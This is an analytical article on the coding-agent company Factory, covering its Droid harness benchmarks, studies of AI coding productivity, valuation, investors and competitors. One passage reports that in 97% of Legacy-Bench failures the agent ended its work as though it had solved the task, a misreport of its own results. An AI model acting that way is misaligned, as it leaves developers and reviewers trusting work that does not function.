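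| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 33.0% (Claude Code) | 1.6 points |

Droid led in every pair, but by an average of only two points. The choice of model made a far bigger difference. Droid's pass rate ranged from 16.9% with Kimi K2.5 to 42.5% with GPT-5.3 Codex.

Factory published no margins of error, and the leads are small enough for chance to matter. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that rerunning the same agent on hard coding tasks changed the outcome of about 13% of them. If Legacy-Bench has 300 tasks and its results vary as much, two equally good agents could easily finish four points apart. Still, if all the agents were equally good, Droid would win all four comparisons only one time in 16.

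Tchourakov and colleagues also give specific reasons for some of Droid's lead. Gemini CLI finished three tasks without compiling and testing the code, a step that Droid's harness enforces. It lost at least two more to a bug that made it reject valid commands. In a set of 300 tasks, those five would account for 1.7 of the 2.7 points between Droid and Gemini CLI. These advantages are believable, but Google could remove them by fixing the bug and requiring Gemini CLI to compile and test its code.

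The larger problem is that Factory wrote the tasks, built one of the agents being tested and ran the test. Its engineers could have improved Droid by studying the tasks, which rivals couldn't do. Keeping most of the tasks private helps keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison. The public *legacy-bench* entry in Harbor's registry has only ten tasks, each worth ten points, so it can't be used to confirm a three-point lead.

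Legacy-Bench is more useful for finding out what agents do badly. In 97% of failures, the agent ended its work as though it had solved the task. In a payroll example, it calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals wrong, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. COBOL programs often produce plausible output even with an error like this, whereas Java programs usually give an error message that explains what went wrong.

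Agents succeeded at fixing bugs about twice as often as at writing new code, and at writing new code about twice as often as at migrations. Moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked. This makes the 96.1% figure from 2025 harder to accept as a general result, since migrations were the agents' weakest kind of work about six months later. But agents working for Factory's customers have advantages they lacked in this test, including human help and repeated attempts, and models have improved a great deal since April.

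### Does a harness built for many models work better?

Factory bases its claim to beat the model makers on the more general argument that a harness that supports many models will be better. Grinberg made this argument on the Sequoia podcast after Sonya Huang said she would expect a company that designs the model and the harness together to get better results.

He compared this with overfitting, in which a model trained on too narrow a set of data learns the quirks of that data and does worse on anything else. A model trained on the whole internet is more useful to one person than one trained only on that person's files. Grinberg argued that a harness built around one model similarly adapts to that model's quirks, while the lessons from each additional model can improve the harness for every model.

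Grinberg's example was the to-do list. Claude models used to stray from plans, so Claude Code made them keep strictly to a list. OpenAI's models were more methodical, so Codex didn't enforce one. A developer who switched models could therefore lose the list, and during a long migration, compaction might then remove the only record of the seventh step. A harness that supports both companies' models has to keep the list in every case. He conceded that the example may be less relevant now.

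The example gives developers who switch between models a good reason to use one harness, but it is a weaker reason to expect Claude to do better in Droid than in Claude Code, which already had a strict list. Factory also gives different models different editing tools, so part of Droid's quality comes from fitting the harness to each model, as a model maker would.

Designing a model and harness together lets the maker train the model to use the harness's tools. Liu and Han cite research by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on work from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that training varied far less. If Anthropic trains Claude heavily on sessions from Claude Code, Droid may start at a disadvantage with Claude. Factory could reduce that disadvantage by copying the tools Claude has learned to use, but it would then be following Anthropic's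 design.

### Independent comparisons

Some independent results favor the model maker's harness. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compared agents on security challenges. GPT-5 solved 70 in OpenAI's Codex, 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much per run, partly because it kept exploring after the others had stopped. A customer that mostly wants problems solved might gladly pay the extra, but the agents weren't compared at equal cost.

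Buchanan and colleagues found a similar gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a neutral harness. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed 32 times as much time per task. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time cut the gap from 30 points to five. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which matters much more to a developer waiting for a result than for work that runs overnight.

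Other results suggest that the harness makes little difference to how many tasks an agent completes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of coding requests in three harnesses: Codex, OpenHands and Pi. No model had a higher pass rate in any of them than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of the 58 series in mini-SWE-agent.

In the most careful comparison, Liu and Han tested seven models on real software problems in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They repeated runs to measure how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness changed 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the original harness, while changing the model changed 26%.

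Their results for Claude Opus 5.5 bear most directly on Grinberg's claim, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. In three runs on the 45 hardest problems, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. On a set of 391 problems, Claude Code led both by about two points, but the lead wasn't statistically significant. These results give little support to either side of the argument.

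A harness can still do well with one model and badly with another. OpenCode, which works with many companies' models, trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long response hit the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest problems. A company would therefore learn more from testing harnesses with its preferred model than from an overall ranking.

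The choice of harness can affect cost more than pass rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost, from under 10% to about four times, depending on the model. Caching can make tokens much cheaper, so using 40 times as many tokens doesn't necessarily cost 40 times as much.

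Neither pair of researchers tested Droid. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did, but it measured whether models followed instructions, not whether the code worked. It tested eight models in Claude Code, Droid and a third agent called Kilo, using checklists of rules from several sources, including the user's request, the harness and the project's documentation.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed every rule in 40% of tasks in Droid and 28% in Claude Code. The other seven models did so less often in Droid than in Claude Code, which counts against the claim that a harness built for many models helps all of them. When models got partial credit for each rule they followed, all eight scored higher in Droid.

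Neither result is strong evidence, because the harnesses were apparently tested on different tasks. Ding and colleagues' overall averages match their scores for each harness if about 13 of the 217 tasks ran in Droid and about 179 in Claude Code. In that case, Opus's 40% in Droid is about five of 13 tasks. The models and the version of Droid are also about a year old.

Droid's small lead on Factory's own test and the mixed results for other harnesses are not enough to support Grinberg's general claim, though Droid may still be better than its rivals for some customers.

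### Does more code mean more software?

An agent that passes every test may still not help a company produce more useful software. Two large studies of other coding tools give some idea of how much difference those tools make at work.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1).

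The company reached its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold. Developers' output rose only about 12% when they began using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, with weak or no statistical significance. The company also set no limit on spending, so its results are probably better than most companies should expect.

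The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company turned to automated review, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That measure could still miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

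The result most relevant to Factory may be that the gains varied with the age of the code. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was only 12% and not statistically significant, though He and colleagues couldn't fully separate the age of the code from the older technology it used. Factory promotes Droid for modernizing old systems, so a gain at a company with mostly new software may not carry over to Factory's customers.

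More pull requests don't guarantee more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect beyond pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which made it less likely that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

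The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

| Measure of output | After adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
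| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that a company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

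A simplified version with one stage, equal weights and both inputs starting at 1 shows what 0.25 means:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. The full model has several stages, but output is limited for the same reason. Once code is plentiful, the company needs more human effort, or a way to automate that work, to increase output much further.

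Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them.

Neither study shows how well Droid works, because the developers in the first used Cursor and Claude Code, and the second covered GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex. The second also leaves out internal and enterprise software, which is most of Factory's market. Such software, like a bank's payroll system, can be valuable without appearing in an app store.

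Factory's software factory includes agents for review, testing and release, the stages where the gains shrank. If those agents work well, its customers could see a larger increase in finished software than these studies found. Factory could test this by measuring releases, outages and use of the finished software, not just pull requests, before and after customers adopt Droid, and comparing the results with those of similar teams that start later.

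### What happens to engineers

CNA discussed Factory's September round alongside companies such as Coinbase and Block, which were reshaping their workforces around AI and citing higher productivity. Coinbase had already dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, as He and colleagues note. CNA didn't link Droid to the changes at either company.

When Droid launched in 2025, Grinberg told SiliconANGLE that agents would not replace developers, but that developers who used them well would outpace those who did not. But in the 2026 interview, he said he expected some people to lose their jobs in a painful correction after years of overhiring, and that the heads of AI companies should take more responsibility for it. He also expected chief information officers to decide whether to spend each additional dollar on staff or tokens.

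Grinberg argues that engineers will still have work in the longer term because software could solve many problems that nobody is using it for, from poor government websites to drug research. He says engineers will move to that work, and he hopes the move will take six months to a year instead of ten years.

The studies give this view some support, since code review and other human work limited the gains from AI. That could change as agents take over those stages, which is Factory's goal. The app data is less encouraging, because people didn't use more software when more became available. Government services and drug research may be different, since people already want those problems solved, but public agencies and laboratories would still need money to hire the engineers.

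## What supports a $5 billion price?

Factory has not published its revenue. In April 2026, Grinberg and Reyes said it had doubled in each of six months, which would be a 64-fold rise from an unknown starting figure. That could mean growth from $10,000 a month to $640,000, or from $1 million to $64 million.

Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, has no revenue figure for Factory either, so the only option left is to work backward from the price. Investors often compare a young software company's valuation with its annualized revenue. A $5 billion valuation requires $250 million in annualized revenue at a multiple of 20, or $100 million at a multiple of 50.

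The same method gives a rough idea of where Factory stood in April, when its valuation was $1.5 billion:

| April valuation as a multiple of revenue | Annualized revenue in April | Monthly revenue before the six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $75M | $98,000 |
| 50 | $30M | $39,000 |

These starting figures are low for a company that already named MongoDB, Bayer and Ernst & Young as customers, but they are possible because Factory had refunded most or all of its earlier revenue and had only just released its terminal tool. They also imply that the investors who valued Factory at $300 million in September 2025 paid between 256 and 640 times annualized revenue. Either those investors were relying almost entirely on expectations, or April's revenue was higher than the table suggests.

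Factory's growth has probably slowed since April. If revenue had kept doubling every month, it would have risen from $30 million a year to $960 million by September. The $5 billion price would then be only about five times revenue, which is very low for a company growing that fast. If investors used the same multiple of revenue in both rounds, revenue grew 3.3-fold in those five months, or about 27% a month, which would still be exceptional.

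### What customers pay

Individual developers can use Droid for free if they pay a model provider themselves. In November 2026, Amplifying listed plans from $20 to $200 a month for those who use Factory's models. Each plan includes credits, which expensive models use up faster. Sacra reports that Factory also limits use over rolling periods of five hours, seven days and 30 days. Customers who run out can switch to cheaper open-weight models or buy more credits. Large companies negotiate contracts that can include seats, committed spending on usage, dedicated computing capacity and extra support.

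Factory claims to have "hundreds of thousands" of developers as users. If 200,000 of them each paid $20 a month, Factory would take in $48 million a year. Annual revenue of $100 million would require about $42 a month from each, and $250 million about $104. Both amounts are within the range of Factory's public plans, so the user count is compatible with a $5 billion valuation. It is also compatible with much lower revenue, since some of those developers may pay nothing.

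Most of the customers Factory names are large. Doolpa's *Factory Raises $150M at $1.5B Valuation to Scale Enterprise AI Coding Droids* (2026) adds Zapier, which makes software for connecting applications, to the companies on Factory's own April list. According to Sacra, Factory has also disclosed work with two of the world's largest banks. But a company's name on a customer list doesn't show how many people there use Factory, which could be 20 or 20,000.

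Factory gives a size for one customer, the Polish software company Comarch, which has 2,700 seats. At Factory's public prices, those seats would bring in $648,000 to $6.5 million a year. To reach $100 million a year, Factory would need about 15 customers of that size paying the top price, or about 154 paying the lowest. Comarch's actual bill is private and could fall outside this range, because heavy users can spend far more than a subscription costs.

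Factory credits Comarch with "18x dev velocity", but Comarch's chief AI officer, quoted beneath that figure, says Droid is "performing 50% faster". The two figures may measure different things. Factory identifies the customers behind the other nearby results only by industry. One of them, a financial services company, cut the time to merge a change from 4.2 days to six hours. The results suggest that some customers have a reason to renew, but they don't show how much those customers spend.

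Charging by usage lets revenue rise quickly without new customers, because one team can go from a few small jobs to dozens of Missions. Revenue can also fall quickly. For example, a bank might spend $500,000 on model use in one month to move an old system to a new programming language. That would add $6 million to Factory's annualized revenue, even if the bank spent almost nothing the next month. Spending commitments reduce this risk, but Factory hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue they cover.

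### How much Factory keeps

A traditional software company can serve one more customer at very little cost, so it might keep $75 of every $100 in sales as gross profit. Factory has to pay for the use of a model each time Droid reads a file or writes a line of code. Sacra has no estimate of Factory's gross margin, but it has estimated margins of 23% for Replit and 35% for Lovable, which have the same kind of expense and whose products build software from a user's description.

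More autonomous agents take on longer tasks, which use more paid model time and raise the cost of serving each customer. This makes flat subscriptions risky. Without usage limits, a developer on a $20 plan could run agents all day and use hundreds of dollars' worth of model time. Factory limits usage to cap that loss.

Routing work to cheaper models reduces model costs, but the effect on Factory's profit depends on who keeps the savings. In the following example, a customer pays Factory $100 for work that costs Factory $70 in model use. Routing cuts the model cost by 58%, the figure Factory reported in August. The last row assumes the customer pays the model provider directly and pays Factory $15 for its software. The example leaves out hosting and support costs.

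| Arrangement | Factory's revenue | Model cost to Factory | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | $100 | $70 | $30 | 30% |
| Routing, same price | $100 | $29.40 | $70.60 | 71% |
| Routing, price falls with model cost | $42 | $29.40 | $12.60 | 30% |
| Customer's own model account | $15 | $0 | $15 | 100% |

The third row is probably the closest to how Factory charges for usage, because its credit multipliers follow the cost of each model and Grinberg says customers get the savings, which are one of Factory's main selling points. In that case, Factory's margin stays the same, but its revenue and gross profit fall by 58%. The customer would have to give Droid about 2.4 times as much work for Factory to earn what it did before, which may well happen, since people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper.

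By contrast, Factory's margin rises when a customer uses its own model account, because Factory's revenue drops to the price of the software and Factory keeps nearly all of it. In the example, such a customer brings in less than a sixth as much revenue as an unrouted one but half as much gross profit. Two coding companies with equal revenue can therefore be worth very different amounts, and a revenue figure for Factory would be little help in judging its price without its margin. If Factory has $100 million in revenue, the $5 billion price is 167 times gross profit at a 30% margin and 67 times at a 75% margin.

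### What buyers paid for rivals

The Business Index's newsletter article *Factory Hits $5 Billion* (2026) asked whether AI startups' valuations were running ahead of their revenue and customers. Two of Factory's rivals have reported enough to partly answer this.

Cursor is the best documented. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* puts its annualized revenue at $2 billion in February 2026 and $3 billion at the end of April. By early June it had passed $4 billion, according to Artvoice's *Cursor Is Being Acquired By SpaceX For $60 Billion* (2026). In June, SpaceX signed an agreement to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026) reports that the sale closed on August 14.

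Replit raised $400 million at a $9 billion valuation in March 2026. ABC Money's *Series D Funding Rockets Replit To $9B In Six Months* (2026) calls that 60 times current revenue, but the revenue figure is from September 2025, when investors valued Replit at $3 billion. If Replit's revenue had doubled by March, the valuation was 30 times revenue. Replit was aiming for $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which would lower the multiple to nine.

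| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, June 2026 | $60B | $4B | 15 |
| Replit, September 2025 | $3B | $150M | 20 |
| Replit, March 2026 | $9B | $1B (target for the end of 2026) | 9 |
| Cognition, September 2026 | $48B | – | – |
| Blitzy, May 2026 | $1.4B | – | – |
| Factory, September 2026 | $5B | – | – |

At Cursor's multiple of 15, Factory would need $333 million in annualized revenue to be worth $5 billion. A smaller company that is growing faster can justify a higher multiple. If Factory had $100 million in annualized revenue in September, investors paid 50 times revenue. If that revenue triples within a year, $5 billion will be about 17 times revenue, close to Cursor's multiple. Investors would need about that much growth to avoid a loss if Factory's multiple fell to Cursor's level. For them to triple their money, Factory would need a valuation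 of $15 billion, or $1 billion in revenue at Cursor's multiple, and more if it issues new shares.

The Cursor sale is an imperfect guide to Factory's value. SpaceX secured the right to buy at $60 billion in April, when Cursor's revenue was around $3 billion, so the agreed price was closer to 20 times revenue. SpaceX also wanted more than Cursor's sales. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor In $60 Billion All-Stock Deal* describes how valuable Cursor's data is for training SpaceX's own AI models, and reports that Anysphere, Cursor's maker, had been discussing a funding round at $50 billion. SpaceX may have paid the extra $10 billion for that data and for control of the company.

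SpaceX also paid in shares when its own valuation was above $2 trillion. The investor Bill Ackman pointed out that the high valuation made the purchase cheaper for SpaceX's shareholders, who gave up a smaller part of their company. At a valuation of $2.5 trillion, $60 billion is 2.4% of the company. If SpaceX's shares were overpriced by a quarter, Cursor's owners received shares worth $48 billion, and the multiple was 12.

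Cognition's valuation rose from $26 billion to $48 billion between its last two rounds, according to Dina (2026), in *Factory and Cognition CEOs clash over adviser’s exit*. Sacra dates the earlier round to May and gives a valuation of about $25 billion, possibly because it excludes the roughly $1 billion of new money. Cognition's valuation rose about 1.8-fold in four months, compared with 3.3-fold in five months for Factory. Some of Factory's increase probably came from a general rise in what investors would pay for coding companies.

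Blitzy, which also sells coding agents to large companies, could help separate the two effects. Sacra reports that Blitzy raised $200 million in May at a $1.4 billion valuation, almost the same as Factory's a month earlier. If Blitzy's valuation rose by a similar multiple in its next round, that would suggest Factory's had risen mostly with the market.

### The investors' reasons

Sequoia Capital first invested before Factory had a product. According to Sequoia, Shaun Maguire was impressed by Grinberg's physics background and thought he had the emotional intelligence to match it. That may have been a good reason to back a startup in 2023, but it doesn't help determine whether Factory is now worth $5 billion or $2 billion.

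When NEA led the 2025 round, it gave more attention to the product, citing Droid's score of 58.75% on Terminal-Bench, then the best of any command-line agent, and early use by data analysts, product managers and sales engineers. The benchmark is now much weaker evidence. Use outside engineering is more relevant to the current price, because it would let Factory sell to many more employees at each customer. Factory began selling to other departments in earnest only in August 2026, so the September investors had little time to see results.

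In October, Menlo Ventures partner Matt Murphy explained the firm's investment by praising Factory's team and technology, according to *Menlo Ventures respalda a Factory tras críticas de Khosla*, an article from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3. The article also reports that Menlo invested as part of the round at the $5 billion valuation, so a separate deal is unlikely. People close to the deal said the amount was significant and that Menlo might have invested more if there had been room. Cadena 3 doesn't give the amount or say whether it was in addition to the $200 million.

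Menlo, which isn't an investor in Cognition, has a much larger stake in another Factory rival, Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*, put that stake at about $14 billion, nearly three times Factory's entire valuation. Anthropic competes with Factory through Claude Code but also sells it models, so Factory's spending on Claude goes to a company Menlo partly owns. Menlo Ventures (2026) also lists OpenRouter, the model gateway, and Lovable among its investments, and describes a strategy of backing companies at every level of the AI industry. Owning part of Factory fits that strategy even if Menlo expects Anthropic to remain the stronger company.

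None of these reasons includes a revenue figure. The investors probably saw Factory's accounts before they bought, so their decision to pay this price is better evidence than their explanations of it. One of NEA's partners left a board seat to work at Factory, according to *硅谷没有忠诚* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. That is a bigger commitment than investing, because an employee usually has to choose one startup, while a fund can spread its money over dozens.

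### Backers who are also customers

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company that both owns part of Factory and uses Droid. Its spending is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from a company with no shares in Factory, because a shareholder gains when Factory's revenue rises. Still, Nvidia has thousands of engineers and may simply find Droid useful.

Suppose an investor owns 2% of Factory and spends $5 million a year on Droid. If other investors value Factory at 50 times revenue, that spending adds $250 million to Factory's valuation and $5 million to the value of the investor's stake. On paper, the gain offsets the investor's first year of spending. Neither Nvidia's stake nor its spending is public.

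J.P. Morgan is also an investor, but it's unclear whether it is a customer because Factory hasn't named the two global banks it works with. The private-equity firms in the September round, Blackstone and Clearlake, own many other companies that could buy Droid. Those sales could be worth more to Factory than the firms' cash, but more of its sales would then come through its own shareholders.

### A dispute inside Khosla Ventures

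On September 30, two weeks after the round, Grinberg announced that he was cutting ties with Chris Degnan, who had advised Factory for about a year. He accused Degnan of talking to Cognition about a job while hearing private discussions about Factory's business. Degnan, who had been chief revenue officer at the data company Snowflake, then took the same role at Cognition. He said he had already resigned from Factory and had never shared its information, and Cognition denied asking for any.

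Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, sided with Degnan. "You are a struggling second tier competitor," he told Grinberg in a post that Dina quotes from a Forbes report. Khosla's firm had just bought more Factory shares, but it also owns part of Cognition. So does Lux Capital, one of Factory's first investors. Keith Rabois, another Khosla Ventures partner, publicly disagreed with Khosla. According to Huxiu, Rabois thought it ethically indefensible to see a company's board material while interviewing with its direct competitor.

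Hornstein's *Behind Factory Founder's Spat With Cognition Over Key Hire* also describes a split between investors at the same firm. Investors rarely insult a company whose shares they have just bought, so Khosla's remark deserves some weight. But he gave no figures, and he was defending a person he knew against an accusation he considered false. His firm may also have more to gain from Cognition, which is valued at almost ten times as much as Factory.

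Rabois probably knows Factory's finances better than Khosla does. Doolpa reports that Rabois joined Factory's board as part of the April round. Huxiu says that agreements with investors let a venture firm back two competitors but bar the same representative from sitting on both boards, so Khosla may have seen less of Factory's results. But Rabois's comments were about Degnan's conduct, and Factory's success would reflect well on Rabois's decision to invest.

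Degnan's choice may be more informative than either partner's opinion. He had spent a year close to Factory's sales plans, and he says he turned down a full-time job there before going to its rival, Cognition. But Cognition may have offered him more money or a bigger sales team, so his choice doesn't show that he thought Factory was overpriced. Maguire, on the other side, posted about Cognition that "we're sitting on a nuclear weapon to end them". He hasn't explained what the weapon is, so the post isn't evidence of Factory's value.

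### Why new shares can make a company look more valuable

The $5 billion valuation probably overstates what the whole company is worth, because the shares sold in September carry a liquidation preference. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined 135 American startups with valuations of at least $1 billion and estimated that the headline figures averaged 48% above fair value.

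A simplified version of Factory shows how this works. Suppose the company has 96 million ordinary shares and sells 4 million new ones at $50 each. The new investors pay $200 million, and the headline valuation is $5 billion. If someone buys the company, the new investors can take either 4% of the proceeds or their $200 million back before anyone else gets paid. They expect one of two equally likely outcomes:

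| Outcome | Sale price | New investors receive | Ordinary shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $8B | $320M | $7.68B |
| Failure | $80M | $80M | $0 |
| Average | $4.04B | $200M | $3.84B |

On average, the new investors get back the $200 million they paid, so $50 is a fair price for their shares (ignoring the return they would want for waiting and taking risks). But each ordinary share is worth only $40, and the whole company is worth $4.04 billion. The $5 billion valuation is 24% too high because it applies the $50 price to all 100 million shares, as if they all had the same protection.

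Factory's terms favor the new investors less than the ones in this example, because September's investors rank equally with earlier ones. If all of Factory's investors together can claim $420 million, the September investors would get about $38 million from an $80 million sale. They would then have to expect a price of about $9 billion in the successful case to justify paying $200 million. The company would be worth $4.56 billion on average, so the $5 billion headline valuation would be about 10% too high.

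Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30% of the startups they studied had given recent investors seniority over all others, and 15% had promised them a minimum return if the company went public. Such terms inflate a headline valuation much more than ordinary ones do. Forge describes Factory's investors as ranking equally, which rules out the first term, so cutting Factory's valuation by the average overstatement they found would be wrong. The adjustment also shrinks as failure becomes less likely, because the right to get money back first is worth little in a company that is almost certain to sell for more than $5 billion.

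### The fall in AI shares

Factory's investors agreed on the $5 billion price before AI shares fell in October and November 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

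Factory's official valuation is still $5 billion, but investors in its next round will look at what comparable public companies are worth. A cut matching the Nasdaq's fall would value Factory at $4.4 billion, and a cut matching the fall in chip stocks would value it at $3.75 billion. Neither index is a close match for Factory. Chipmakers depend on data center spending, while Factory pays to use AI models and could benefit if an oversupply of computing power made them cheaper to use.

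Revenue growth could also offset a lower multiple. If the multiple fell 25%, Factory would need a third more revenue to be worth the same amount. That would take just over a month at 27% monthly growth, or about six months if growth has slowed to 5% a month.

Investors still seemed to be paying higher prices for at least one private AI company in November. LangChain raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Platform LangChain Reaches $3B as Enterprises Build In*. That was 2.4 times its October 2025 valuation. The news came out on November 12, a week after the Nasdaq's worst day, so the investors may have set the price before the fall. Most of the increase could also have happened earlier in the year.

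## Can Factory compete with its own suppliers and larger rivals?

Factory buys models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three also sell coding agents that compete with Factory's Droid. When a developer runs Claude in Droid, Anthropic earns money from the model and Factory earns money from the software around it. If the developer switches to Claude Code, Anthropic earns the money from both.

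Pat Grady, who interviewed Grinberg for Sequoia Capital in 2026, called Factory "a little bit of a dark horse" and said Claude Code, Cognition and others had a lead. Grady's firm owns part of Factory, so he had no reason to understate its position. Amplifying ranks Factory's Droid 11th in its index of coding agents, and in October it counted about 113,900 pieces of public work on GitHub credited to Droid. That count excludes private repositories, so Factory could be doing better among large companies than the figure suggests.

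### Claude Code and Codex

By June 2026, more than five million people used OpenAI's Codex each week, according to Sacra. OpenAI bundles it into the ChatGPT contracts that many large companies already have, so their engineers can start using it without a new purchase. Factory usually has to get a separate contract approved first.

About a fifth of those Codex users were not developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. When Factory began selling Droid to finance and marketing departments in August, OpenAI already had around a million non-developer users.

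Claude Code spread mainly through individual developers who chose it themselves. Companies can also run it through their existing Amazon or Google cloud accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding audit logs, access controls and sandboxing, features that Sacra thinks used to set Factory apart.

The model makers also control prices. Anthropic announced in August that it would permanently raise Claude Code's standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14, as Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor* reports. This effectively cuts the price by 20% for subscribers who use their whole allowance. To match the increase, Factory would have to buy the extra model use from Anthropic, while Anthropic pays only for the computing.

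Suppose a task costs Anthropic $4 in computing, and Factory pays $10 for the same model use. Anthropic can charge $8 for the task in Claude Code and make $4, while Factory would lose $2 at that price. Factory can cut its cost by routing some of the work to cheaper models. The 20% saving from its benchmark tests would bring the cost down to $8, enough to break even, and the 58% saving it reported for customers' sessions would bring it down to $4.20, almost as low as Anthropic's. Factory can therefore match the model makers on price for customers with plenty of easy work, but probably not for those who mostly need a frontier model. Anthropic could also move easy tasks to its own smaller models.

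### Cursor and Cognition

Cursor and Cognition each own an editor, the program in which developers read and write code. Cursor started as an editor and later added agents that work in the background. Cognition sells an editor called Windsurf alongside its agent, Devin. Developers who have one of these editors open all day can hand work to its agent without changing programs. Factory's Droid works alongside many editors, but Factory doesn't own one. Owning an editor may matter less as agents do more work unattended and developers spend less time in one.

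In July, Cursor began offering Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Since SpaceX bought Cursor in August, Cursor's engineers have also had access to SpaceX's Colossus computing cluster, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Cursor can therefore offer a model from its own parent company, while Factory has to buy or host models that others made.

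Cognition is Factory's closest rival because it sells a similar agent, Devin, to the same kinds of customers. In a December 3 post announcing a funding round at a $78 billion valuation, Cognition (2026) named Goldman Sachs, Citi, Mercedes-Benz, NASA and the US Navy as customers. Citi has deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers, about five times the 2,700 seats at Comarch, the only Factory customer with a published seat count.

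Cognition's customer list also includes Nvidia, which uses Droid and owns part of Factory, and Fireworks, which supplies Factory with models. Some large companies evidently buy more than one coding agent. So Factory could still sell to companies that already use Devin, but a well-known company may also be on Factory's customer list without preferring Droid.

Cognition's newest product, Devin Bots, comes close to Factory's idea of a software factory. Each Bot continuously maintains one area of a company's software. For example, it can turn each bug report into a finished fix or keep an Android app matched to the iPhone version. Cognition reports that about 20% of Devin sessions now involve security work, and that the number of Devin pull requests merged each day rose 95% between its September funding round and December. Factory has given no comparable figure, so it is unclear whether the company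 is catching up or falling further behind.

Khosla Ventures led Factory's April round and co-led Cognition's December round with four other firms. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round* reports that SpaceX had also approached Cognition about buying it.

### GitHub and the cloud providers

Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts the code that many agents work on. Companies also use GitHub to record bugs, review pull requests and control who can approve a change. When Droid finishes a task for a GitHub customer, its pull request goes to GitHub.

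GitHub can therefore offer an agent at the point where the work begins. According to Sacra, GitHub now lets Claude, Codex, its own Copilot and custom agents run with shared context under a single set of controls. Plans for organizations start at $19 to $39 per user per month, which Sacra believes is less than Factory charges. A company can switch between Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents without adding another supplier. Factory, however, supports GitLab, a competing code host, which helps with companies that use both GitHub and GitLab.

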